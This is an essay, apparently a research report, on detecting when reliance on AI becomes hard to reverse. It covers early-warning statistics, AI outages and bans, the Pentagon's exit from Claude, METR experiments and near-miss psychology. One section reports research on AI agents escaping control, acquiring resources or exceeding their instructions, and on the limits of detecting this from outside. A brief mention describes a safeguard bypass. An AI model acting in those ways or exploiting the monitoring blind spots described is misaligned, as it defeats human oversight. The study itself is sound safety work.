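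The rise at 10% damage was small. A reading from the damaged drone was higher than one from the intact drone 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, it was higher 76% of the time. In calm conditions, the signal therefore appeared at a third to a half of the damage that would bring the drone down. In demanding flights, however, the drone sometimes lost control at 15% damage, which left little margin between the warning and the failure. The signal did not show how close the drone was to its limit, which also depended on the control software. A similar drone with more tolerant software could still hover at 55% damage.

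Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) later measured how far ahead the warning came in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, using recordings of drones that had lost control after spinning very fast. On one small drone, the warning came an average of 0.44 seconds before loss of control, and the method could give at most 0.9 seconds' warning. On a second drone, it detected all 34 losses of control but also raised an alarm in 2 of 11 normal flights. Autocorrelation alone had caused too many false alarms, so they also compared each flight with recordings of normal ones.

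A warning of 0.44 seconds is long for a drone, whose controller makes 4,000 adjustments a second. At 500 readings a second, the warning spans 220 readings. A hospital that measured delegation once a month would need more than 18 years to collect that many.

### Looking back at known collapses

Suppose that a historian in 2040 studies a profession that has lost its skills and finds that autocorrelation rose in the years before. The rise may only reflect how she chose her case, so it would not be enough to confirm the method.

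In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) demonstrated the problem by simulating systems that were not approaching any threshold. They generated 20,000 random series and kept the few hundred that had, by chance, strayed very far from their normal level. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise beforehand in these series, even in a model with only one stable state, which cannot tip. To stray that far, a series has to take many steps in the same direction, so successive readings resemble each other and their spread widens. Researchers who select only the series that ended badly will therefore tend to find this pattern whether or not a threshold was near.

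Boettiger and Hastings had earlier called this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits it when he argues that a coincidence would be very unlikely if the defendant were innocent, and forgets that he found the defendant by searching for that coincidence. To avoid it, the historian would also have to examine professions that kept their skills and check how many show the same rise.

A useful alarm must also sound more often when a threshold is near than when it is not. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested for this difference using three data sets. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and generated 500 artificial series from each model. They set the alarm to sound for 5% of the stable series, then counted how many of the series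 approaching a tipping point set it off.

| Data | Readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

In two of the three cases, rising variance worked no better as a warning than random alarms. Comparing models worked much better, especially with the longest series. But the artificial collapses followed exactly the kind of tipping that both methods assume, which gave them an advantage they would lack in practice.

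Suppose a health ministry monitors 1,000 hospitals, 50 of which are approaching a tipping point. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 48 of the other 950 hospitals set off the alarm. If the method catches 25% of the real cases, it finds 12 or 13 of them, so about one alarm in five is genuine. If it catches 5%, one alarm in twenty is genuine, which is no better than picking hospitals at random. Even with the 61% detection rate, most of the alarms would be false.

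### Shocks, speed and smooth change

Boettiger and Hastings explain why a shock gives so little warning. A very large chance deviation may take an extremely long time to occur, but it happens quickly once it begins, so any rise in autocorrelation occurs during the event itself. If half of a hospital's radiologists left in one month for better-paid jobs elsewhere, its records from the previous five years would probably have contained no sign of it.

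For the method to give skilful predictions, conditions must also change much more slowly than the system recovers, according to Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. Their other requirements are that random disturbances are small and that the observer can estimate the system's stability and how uncertain that estimate is. Finally, the trend must continue for long enough to extrapolate it, which even a very good fit to past data does not guarantee.

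In one of their examples, the pressure on a system rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off either below or above the tipping point. Early in the rise, recovery slows in both cases, so an observer can't tell which one she is in. Similarly, AI capability in a field might or might not level off before people stop practising the skill, and no measurement of the people would settle which.

Extrapolation also depends on the kind of tipping point. In the standard case, where the stable state meets the ridge and both vanish, the *square* of the return rate falls in a straight line as conditions change steadily. In Park and colleagues' equations, the return rate itself falls in a straight line as AI capability grows. If a hospital measures a return rate of 0.5, and three years later one of 0.4, it has a little over five years left before it tips under the standard assumption. Under Park and colleagues'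 equations, with AI improving steadily, it has twelve. Both assumptions fit the two measurements, so the hospital can't tell from them which is right.

One system's tipping can also cause another to tip. Ashwin and colleagues studied pairs of systems in which a slow one influences a faster one. When the slow system tips, it suddenly pushes the fast one much harder, so any warning for the fast one lasts only as long as the slow one takes to tip. For example, a country's training of radiologists might decline for thirty years and then collapse within three. A hospital that watched only its own staff would have at most three years' warning, even though the decline began decades earlier.

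Slow systems pose a different problem because they can pass a tipping point long before the effects show. According to Dakos and colleagues, models suggest that the Amazon rainforest could pass its tipping point decades before the trees die back. The first generation of supervisors Bainbridge describes, who learned the job by hand, could hide a loss of skill for just as long.

False alarms have several causes besides chance. Recovery also slows before some smooth and reversible changes, so slower recovery does not show whether a collapse or a harmless adjustment is coming. Radiologists who gradually move from routine scans to difficult cases, and could easily move back, might produce the same signal as radiologists who are losing their skill. When two pressures act at once, the indicators can conflict even if each pressure alone would give a clear signal.

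Better instruments can also cause a false alarm. A new satellite sensor with less random error makes successive readings more alike, which raises autocorrelation even if the forest has not changed. Dakos and colleagues suggest checking whether variance falls at the same time, which would suggest that the sensor caused the rise. A hospital that introduced a more reliable skills test would have to make the same check.

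### Stock markets

Long and frequent records are not always enough for the method to work. Stock exchanges have recorded prices for over a century, yet Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no critical slowing down in three American and two European stock indices before major crashes. The variance of prices did rise before the crashes, but they warn that it can also give false alarms.

They conclude that the crashes were probably caused by increasingly strong shocks rather than by a market that had lost its ability to recover. Rising variance would then be a sign of stronger shocks, which could help a bank decide how much money to hold in reserve, but it would not show that the market was close to a threshold. A crash can look just like a tipping point on a chart but have happened in another way, and the same may be true of a sudden loss of skill.

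### Would the method work for dependence on AI?

The data would have to cover three things that *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes: what people can do, how much they have come to rely on AI, and how much work they actually hand over to it. A hospital's rules directly affect only the last of these, and people may behave differently under the same rule as their skills and habits change. The amount of work handed over could therefore stay steady while skill declines, and a sudden rise might only mean that the rules had changed.

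Delegation is the easiest of these to record. Software can log every scan, whether a radiologist opened it, and whether she changed the result. Skill is harder to measure, because someone has to test people without the AI, and the results are noisy. If a department performs 100 colonoscopies a week and finds growths in 30% of them on average, chance alone typically moves the weekly figure by 4 or 5 percentage points. The studies of colonoscopy compared a few periods before, during and after the use of AI, which is enough to estimate an average loss but not to see whether doctors take longer to recover from a bad month.

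The worked example shows roughly how long the records would have to be. Suppose an observer wants to distinguish a return rate of 0.5, at a K of 0.5, from one of 0.15, at a K of 0.85. The standard error of an estimated return rate r is roughly the square root of 2r/T, where T is the length of the record. For the difference to be twice its standard error, she needs about 42 time units of data at each value of K. Once the gap between readings is shorter than the recovery time, taking readings more often barely helps, because the error depends on the length of the record.

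If the time unit is a month, this means three and a half years of data at each level of AI capability. Even if the unit is a week, the two records would take almost twenty months. By Park and colleagues' benchmark scores, K rose in fourteen months from 0.57 for the GPT-3.5 of March 2023 to 0.94 for GPT-4o in May 2024. Real use changes more slowly than benchmark scores because hospitals need time to buy and install new systems. But when a supplier replaces the model, conditions can change for every customer in a day.

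The method also needs a baseline from a time when the system was healthy. Van Beers and colleagues could compare a damaged drone with an intact one, and they point out that a drone already close to instability would make a misleading reference. In occupations where most people already use AI every day, it is largely too late to record how they worked without it. Hospitals that have not yet bought an AI system can still record a baseline before they do.

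| What the method needs | What exists | What someone would have to collect |
|---|---|---|
| A long, frequent record of delegation | Logs in some AI systems | The share of work people hand over each week, defined the same way through every update |
| A record of unaided skill | Studies lasting weeks or months | Regular tests on comparable cases without AI |
| A healthy baseline | Workplaces that have not adopted AI | At least several recovery times of data before adoption |
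| Slowly changing conditions | Rarely, since new models arrive in steps | The date of every model update and rule change, to separate their effects |

The method needs the slow change described in the last row, and collecting more data cannot provide it. At the present speed of adoption, the method is therefore unlikely to give warning of a national tipping point in dependence on AI. It is more likely to work where a system and its rules stay the same for years, as they might in a hospital with a long contract.

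Hospitals can also measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from years of small fluctuations. After a staff shortage has increased delegation, a department could record how many weeks the radiologists take to resume their usual share of the reading. In Park and colleagues' model, people who have already lost the skill hand everything back to the machine almost as soon as it returns from an outage, whereas people in the self-reliant state were hardly using it before. A few such episodes could show which state a department is in, but not where the threshold is.

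Dakos and colleagues describe another use that does not require a forecast. Ecologists compare how quickly similar forests in different places recover and give priority to the slowest. A health ministry could compare departments in the same way and send trainers first to those where delegation stays high longest after a disturbance. It would have to allow for differences in workload and equipment. Some slow departments might still be safe, in which case their staff would receive some unnecessary training.

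All of these warnings assume that the pull back towards a stable state weakens before the tipping point. If the cost of going back to work without the AI system rises each year until the hospital's board will no longer pay it, the board passes its point of no return without any critical slowing down. Radiologists might recover from every bad week as quickly as before, even as their number fell and the number of scans grew. To anticipate the point of no return, the board would need regular estimates of what it would cost to work without the system.

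## How dependent on AI are people and institutions now, and which signs are being watched?

Most published figures on AI measure how many people use it, and hardly any measure how much they would lose by stopping. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, a figure cited by Sharma, McCain and colleagues in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

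Programmers have gone furthest in relying on AI. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. At Google, AI was already generating more than a quarter of new code in October 2024. Outside the AI companies, the share is probably much lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code accounts for about 4% of the changes people submit to GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

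None of these numbers measures what people would lose if AI went away. Suppose a team of programmers merged 100 changes a week before they had AI, and AI now writes 80% of their code. Their loss without AI would depend on how much more they now produce and whether they can still program. If the team still merges 100 changes a week, it could lose the AI and carry on much as before. If it now merges 300, losing the AI would cut its output by about two-thirds. The drop would be larger still if half the team had forgotten how to program or never learned.

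A better way to find out how dependent people and institutions are on AI is to take it away and see what happens. Governments, technical faults and one experiment have cut off access in the past few years, though seldom for long.

### A ban and some outages

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the GitHub activity of more than 8,000 professional users to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made much more use of tools for getting round internet blocks.

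The programmers may therefore have recovered because they went back to working as they had a few months earlier, before ChatGPT existed, or because they regained access to ChatGPT. Only the first explanation would mean that they could do without it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later analysed more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and no longer found the large drop. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code under the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the larger sample changed the result so much, the safest conclusion is that the ban, which lasted four weeks and began when the chatbot was four months old, did little lasting damage to anyone's output.

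Outages are a cleaner test in one respect, because users don't expect them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Some investors were evidently using it to make sense of the news and did not replace it immediately. But when a chatbot is expected back within a few hours, the easiest response is usually to wait. A short outage therefore mostly measures how much work people are willing to postpone, and doesn't show what they would do if the chatbot stayed down for more than a month.

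Both tests are also old. They involved much weaker systems, which people used mainly for advice and drafts, at a time when few organisations had rebuilt their work around AI.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made a new AI model unavailable within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The government was worried about a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

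The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but neither its statement nor the later post gives figures for what customers lost or how many went to a competitor. The loss was probably small for most of them, because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available and customers had been using those until three days before. Three days is too short a time to retrain staff or dismiss the people who do the work by hand. If the government had withdrawn a model that hospitals or banks had built on for three years, the same eighteen days could have done much more harm.

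The episode shows that users may get no notice when a model is withdrawn. The order took effect immediately, so a customer who needed a week to set up a fallback would have gone that week without one. The model that came back was also slightly different. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. Anyone who had tailored their work closely to the 9 June version would have had to adjust it again.

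### Seven months to leave one supplier

The US Department of Defense had far more to replace when it was told to stop using Claude, which it had used since 2024. Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools government agencies used for classified work. Early in 2026 the department and the company fell out because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider. On 28 February the US and Israel attacked Iran, and sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in its strikes.

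The first official estimates were optimistic. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer thought the change could take more than a month. On 10 September, two weeks after the six months had run out, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, a little over seven months after the order, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

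People involved disagree about when the military stopped using Claude in Maven, its main platform for organising intelligence. Michael said all the work on Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. But a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people familiar with the matter who said Claude was part of Maven. Some of them said the military was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran a week before the announcement. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

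Kahn may well be right, but the seven months reflect more than technical difficulty. The country was at war, so staff had a strong reason to keep a tool they knew. The department and Anthropic were also in court throughout, and some officials may have waited to see whether they would have to stop using the company's AI at all. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August over the wider federal restrictions, and that an appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's own designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The BBC found no official explanation for the delay.

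It is also hard to say what the military lost. Michael claimed that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he was in charge of the change and unlikely to say otherwise. Another official told Vincent that using Claude at home took twenty minutes for work that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as building agents or using AI inside an email inbox, more than the choice of model.

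People who work with a system for two years learn where it tends to go wrong, and no comparison of models would show the loss of that knowledge when the system is replaced. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Power users, who had built the most customised ways of working and knew Claude's weaknesses best, would be the most exposed.

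### One supplier, or AI as such

During those seven months, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with those of several other companies rather than learning to work without AI. Michael called it a mistake ever to have relied on a single company. Meanwhile, one official told staff not to bring any product into the office that they had not run through AI at least once. The department no longer depended on Anthropic, but its overall dependence on AI may well have grown.

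When asked how dependent they are on AI, companies also tend to answer about their dependence on particular suppliers. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that, after the order, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it expected little impact because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) This may be true, but it leaves open what Lockheed Martin would do without any LLM vendor.

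Losing all AI scan readers can cost a hospital far more than losing one supplier. Suppose that working without an AI reader costs the hospital 300,000 a month in overtime and delays. If it loses its supplier and takes three months to install a different supplier's product, it loses 900,000. A second contract that it can activate in three days cuts that loss to about 30,000. But if all such products have to go, perhaps because they share a flaw or a court rules against them, and training enough human readers takes five years, the hospital loses 18 million even with the second contract.

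The second contract may even make a failure of all suppliers more damaging, because a board that feels safe with two suppliers has less reason to keep the remaining readers in practice. Having several suppliers is still sensible, since one failing is much more likely than all failing, but it shouldn't count as evidence that an organisation could go back to working without AI. The customers who lost Fable 5 had other models, and the Italians had ways round the block, so neither case is much evidence about going back either.

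### Developers who would not work without AI

METR came closest to testing dependence on AI, though it did so accidentally. In early 2025 it asked experienced programmers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer on average with AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 39%), so these programmers would have lost no time without it.

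METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks. This time, AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one. By these estimates, removing AI would make the original group's tasks take about 22% longer and the new group's about 4% longer. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

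METR does not trust these numbers, because programmers had begun to avoid working without AI. More of them now declined to take part in the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

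The result can be distorted if programmers hold back tasks that would take them much longer without AI. One programmer in the study mentioned avoiding tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose that 20 tasks in every 100 are like that and the other 80 take 2 hours either way. If programmers submit all 100, the average task takes 2 hours with AI and 5.6 hours without, so losing AI nearly triples the time. If they hold back half of those 20, losing AI appears to double the time. If they hold back all 20, it appears to make no difference. METR thinks the real distortion is limited, because only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be affected, but that its figures probably understate how much AI now helps.

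Programmers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. METR had cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which also discouraged people from taking part. The first experiment showed that programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. And with ten years' experience, most of these programmers could surely still work without AI if they had to.

A point of no return depends on what people are willing to accept, which an experiment could measure directly by varying the pay. If a programmer will give up AI for a month for an extra 10 dollars an hour this year but wants an extra 60 next year, going back has become harder for that programmer, regardless of any change in skill. METR paid two different rates, but in separate experiments. The second had mostly different people and newer AI systems, so nobody can separate the effect of pay from the effects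 of those changes.

The trouble will probably get worse, since every improvement in AI gives people another reason to avoid the group that works without it. METR is considering experiments that are shorter and better paid, or that give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but it expects that this would drive even more people away. In effect, programming is losing the healthy baseline that early-warning methods need because people like using AI.

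### The signs that researchers propose to watch

Three recent projects try to track where AI is taking society without restricting anyone's access to AI. In March 2026, Thomä and Caldecott, of the Berlin research group Theia Finance Labs and the University of Oxford, launched Silicon Boundaries, a list of limits beyond which AI and related technologies would do a society more harm than good. In June, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposed using publicly available information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. Several months earlier, Sharma and colleagues had searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people were handing over their own judgement.

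| | What it measures | Threshold | Who holds the data | Possible lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomä and Caldecott | Damage to society in nine areas, such as trust, health and financial stability | Planned, but none set so far | Nobody yet, as the indicators are still in development | Unknown until there are thresholds |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Traces of AI systems doing more than their operators intended or realise | None | Some is public, but AI and cloud companies hold the most telling records | Little for a sudden escape, perhaps years for a slow drift |
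| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions | None, only four grades of severity | Anthropic | Perhaps months, if anyone knew what a rise leads to |

### Silicon Boundaries

The idea of boundaries for AI comes from the planetary boundaries of environmental science, which are nine limits on matters such as climate and fresh water. Researchers judged that the world had crossed seven of them by 2025. In version 0.1 of their report, Thomä and Caldecott named nine categories and more than thirty individual boundaries for AI. The current project page, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, lists 45. The report gives 1.5°C of warming as a limit for climate but prints question marks in place of the corresponding number for AI.

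Finding those numbers will be harder than it was for the climate. As Thomä explains in Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), the boundaries move. Good regulation and strong institutions allow a society to absorb more AI safely, while weak ones bring the boundary closer. Suppose AI use stands at 60 on some scale, grows by 10 a year, and becomes harmful at 100. If the boundary stays fixed, society reaches it in four years. If institutions decay and the boundary falls by 10 a year, society reaches it in two. If the boundary rises by 10 a year, society never reaches it. Even an accurate measurement of AI use would therefore not be enough to show how much time is left.

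The bigger problem is that most of these boundaries mark where harm begins to exceed benefit, not where people become dependent. The hospital in its eighth year may still benefit on balance from its scan reader, even at three times the price, but be unable to stop using it. A school might find that a chatbot does more harm than good and stop using it the same day. Thomä and Caldecott say that crossing a boundary may sometimes trigger an irreversible tipping point, but they don't say how to tell when it would.

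One item on their list, under rights and consent, does concern whether reliance can be reversed. It covers AI systems that nobody can recall, such as agents that run on a blockchain or on a network with no single off switch. Someone could count these systems today, before a threshold is agreed. The other items depend on a three-year research programme that includes indicators and scoring by experts. Expert scores could help compare countries or years, though they would reflect what experts already suspect.

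### Looking for lost control from the outside

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the monitoring of weapons programmes. They consider two ways people could lose control of AI. An agent might escape from where it runs and acquire resources, which they think current systems cannot fully do. Or an institution might deploy an agent properly and then fail to notice that it has gone beyond its instructions. The second case does not require more capable AI than exists now.

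Researchers have listed twelve signs and rated how feasible and how valuable each would be to watch. They gave high ratings on both counts to conversations, published by users, in which an AI system seems to manipulate or disobey them. Traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models rated high for value but only medium for feasibility. Copies of an AI system spreading across the internet would be hard to spot without a regulator's powers.

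Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings can show an institution drifting towards AI. They are the evidence closest to the hospital's problem but get less attention, and the list rates them high for feasibility and medium for value. Posts that a hospital leaves empty, for example, appear in its budget for years before anyone tries to fill them again. Such records are public in many countries and can be read without access to the AI system.

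Bollinger and colleagues also found, from several lines of evidence, that people supervise agents less as the agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and give it authority they never meant to give. Detecting this would require watching the people more than the agents. The hospital's radiologists changed in the same way when they stopped checking every scan. According to the paper, no existing technical framework covers this decline in supervision.

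The proposal is more modest than its list suggests. Its main methods are meant to work without help from AI companies, but the paper acknowledges that model logs and other revealing records are private, and that only cloud companies can see the crucial traffic. Outsiders will see even less as more people run AI on their own machines. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information cannot be used to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They have had no confirmed case to test the method on, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

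### What people tell Claude

The study of conversations has by far the most data. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude itself to grade conversations from one week in December 2025 instead of reading each one themselves. They looked for cases in which the AI might leave someone with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases.

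Sharma and colleagues also graded "reliance and dependency", roughly by how well people could manage without AI. At the lowest level, people use AI as one tool among many and manage normally without it. At the moderate level they have difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level they cannot function without it. The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations at the two higher levels, so at least one conversation in 390 reached them. Some of these users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the cases, the people or services that might otherwise have helped were absent, estranged or rejected.

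Judging by what they wrote, those users would suffer a real loss if the AI disappeared. But they wrote this while the AI was available, and people don't always know how they would cope without it. The study also analyses each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person became more dependent over a year, or how many people the 3,850 conversations represent.

By design, the study also leaves out the kind of dependence that matters most at work. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that does not count is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. By that standard, a hospital whose radiologists can no longer read scans might raise no concern. Software development made up around 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates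 of concern, below 1%, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. Yet programmers would not take part in METR's experiment without AI.

To track trends over time, Sharma and colleagues had to use a different sample, because Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations long enough. They graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They could not establish why it rose. Users may have become more trusting, or the kind of person who rates conversations may have changed. Such a rise would be visible within months, but it would be a warning only if someone had shown that it tends to come before some later harm.

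Users also rated these conversations higher than average, so an AI company that used customer approval to judge when its customers had become too dependent would probably get the wrong answer.

### Signs that the way back is closing

None of these projects measures whether people could still give up the AI systems they rely on. For an organisation, that depends mainly on how much of the work its staff can do without AI, whether its fallback works in practice, and how long it takes to change supplier. All of these are easier to measure than how close a society is to a tipping point.

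Some invented numbers illustrate the earlier hospital example. When the hospital buys the scan reader, it produces 600 scans a day and has 12 radiologists, who can each read 50 a day unaided. The table shows what happens as three radiologists retire, doctors order twice as many scans, and three of the remaining radiologists get out of practice.

| | Scans the AI reads | Readers who can work unaided | Scans they can read per day | Scans produced per day | Share the staff could handle |
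|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | 100% | 12 | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| After the retirements | 100% | 9 | 450 | 600 | 75% |
| After scans double | 100% | 9 | 450 | 1,200 | 38% |
| After three lose practice | 100% | 6 | 300 | 1,200 | 25% |

Use of the machine is 100% in every row, but the last column shows the staff becoming less able to cover the work without it. The board can also use that column to set its own limit. If 30% of the 1,200 daily scans are urgent, the staff need to be able to read 360 a day to keep patients safe during a long failure. They can still do this after the number of scans doubles, but not once three of them are out of practice. Below 360, switching off the machine would begin to harm urgent patients. The board can see this limit approaching, though it isn't a tipping point.

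The hospital has to count its readers with a test, because a staff list would still show nine in the last row. METR's experience suggests that the test should be mandatory. The radiologists most willing to work without AI for a day are probably those who are still good at it, so testing only volunteers would make the hospital look safer than it is.

A fallback also needs to be tested under realistic conditions. Sending one day's scans to the neighbouring hospital would show whether its computers accept the files and whether its staff have time to read them. Estimates of how long it takes to change supplier need similar caution, since the Pentagon allowed itself six months and took more than seven. Given the disagreement about Maven, it may also help to define in advance what counts as having left a supplier.

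Hardly anyone seems to publish regular figures on whether people and firms could stop using AI. The Census Bureau measures only whether firms use it. Researchers have tested a few dozen doctors without AI, but only in one-off studies. Rules in some industries require firms to have plans for leaving a supplier, but having a plan doesn't show how long leaving would take. The Pentagon's progress became public because of a political quarrel and because reporters kept asking. AI companies could use their own records to see how many customers wait, switch to another of their models or leave when a model goes down, and Anthropic must have such records for the eighteen days without Fable 5.

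## Do accidents and near misses warn people in time?

Organisations rarely remove a system to see how they would manage without it, so they learn about its risks mostly from its failures. A failure that hurts nobody should be a chance to learn about a risk before it causes harm, but people may instead take the harmless outcome as evidence that they were safe.

### Why a lucky escape reassures people

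Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count near misses as successes. After a near miss, people feel safer even if the statistical risk is the same, and they become more willing to take the same chance again.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on in weather that might wreck it. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also learned about earlier near misses, and that group was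 more willing to drive on.

Someone who knows nothing about a danger learns a little from surviving it, but these people already had the failure data, so a few lucky escapes should hardly have changed their minds.

A near miss can be as informative as a disaster. In an invented example, the hospital's board thinks its scan reader is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one makes a dangerous error in 1% of months and a bad one in 10%. Half of these errors harm a patient, and the other half do no harm, perhaps because a doctor happens to order a second scan.

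| What happens in a month | If the reader is good | If the reader is bad | Chance that it is bad, given such a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous error | 99% | 90% | 48% |
| Near miss | 0.5% | 5% | 91% |
| Harm to a patient | 0.5% | 5% | 91% |

The board should be just as worried after a near miss as after a death. But if it records only whether a patient came to harm, it can't tell a month with a near miss from a month without incident. Its estimate of the probability that the reader is bad then falls from 50% to 49%, when it should have risen to 91%.

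In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people's reactions to a near miss depend on how they interpret it. People took more risks afterwards if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes and for an oil rig in the path of a storm. Hospital staff might therefore react differently to the same misread scan depending on whether the report begins with the patient's recovery or with the missed tumour.

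### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can go on for years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with rubber rings in the joints to keep hot gas in. The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring had strength to spare and that a second ring behind it provided backup, and judged the risk acceptable. When they found damage again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

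On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching the shuttle *Challenger* the next morning, because it would be much colder than at any earlier launch. NASA managers questioned their evidence, and the company's own managers withdrew the advice. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. In her account, each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before. In the same way, the hospital's radiologists could go from checking every scan to checking only the doubtful ones.

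The damage contained a usable warning. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damaged rings on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. The discussion the night before the launch had focused on flights with damage, which included both warm and cold days. The link between cold and damage becomes clear only when the flights without damage are included.

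People study *Challenger* because it ended badly, a weakness in Vaughan's case that Boettiger and Hastings would recognise. NASA also accepted many faults that never killed anyone, and it could not have flown if it had stopped for every one. But the same thing happened again in 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After *Challenger*, NASA had grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joints that failed, but it had changed less in how it judged later faults.

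### Drift towards a limit nobody can feel

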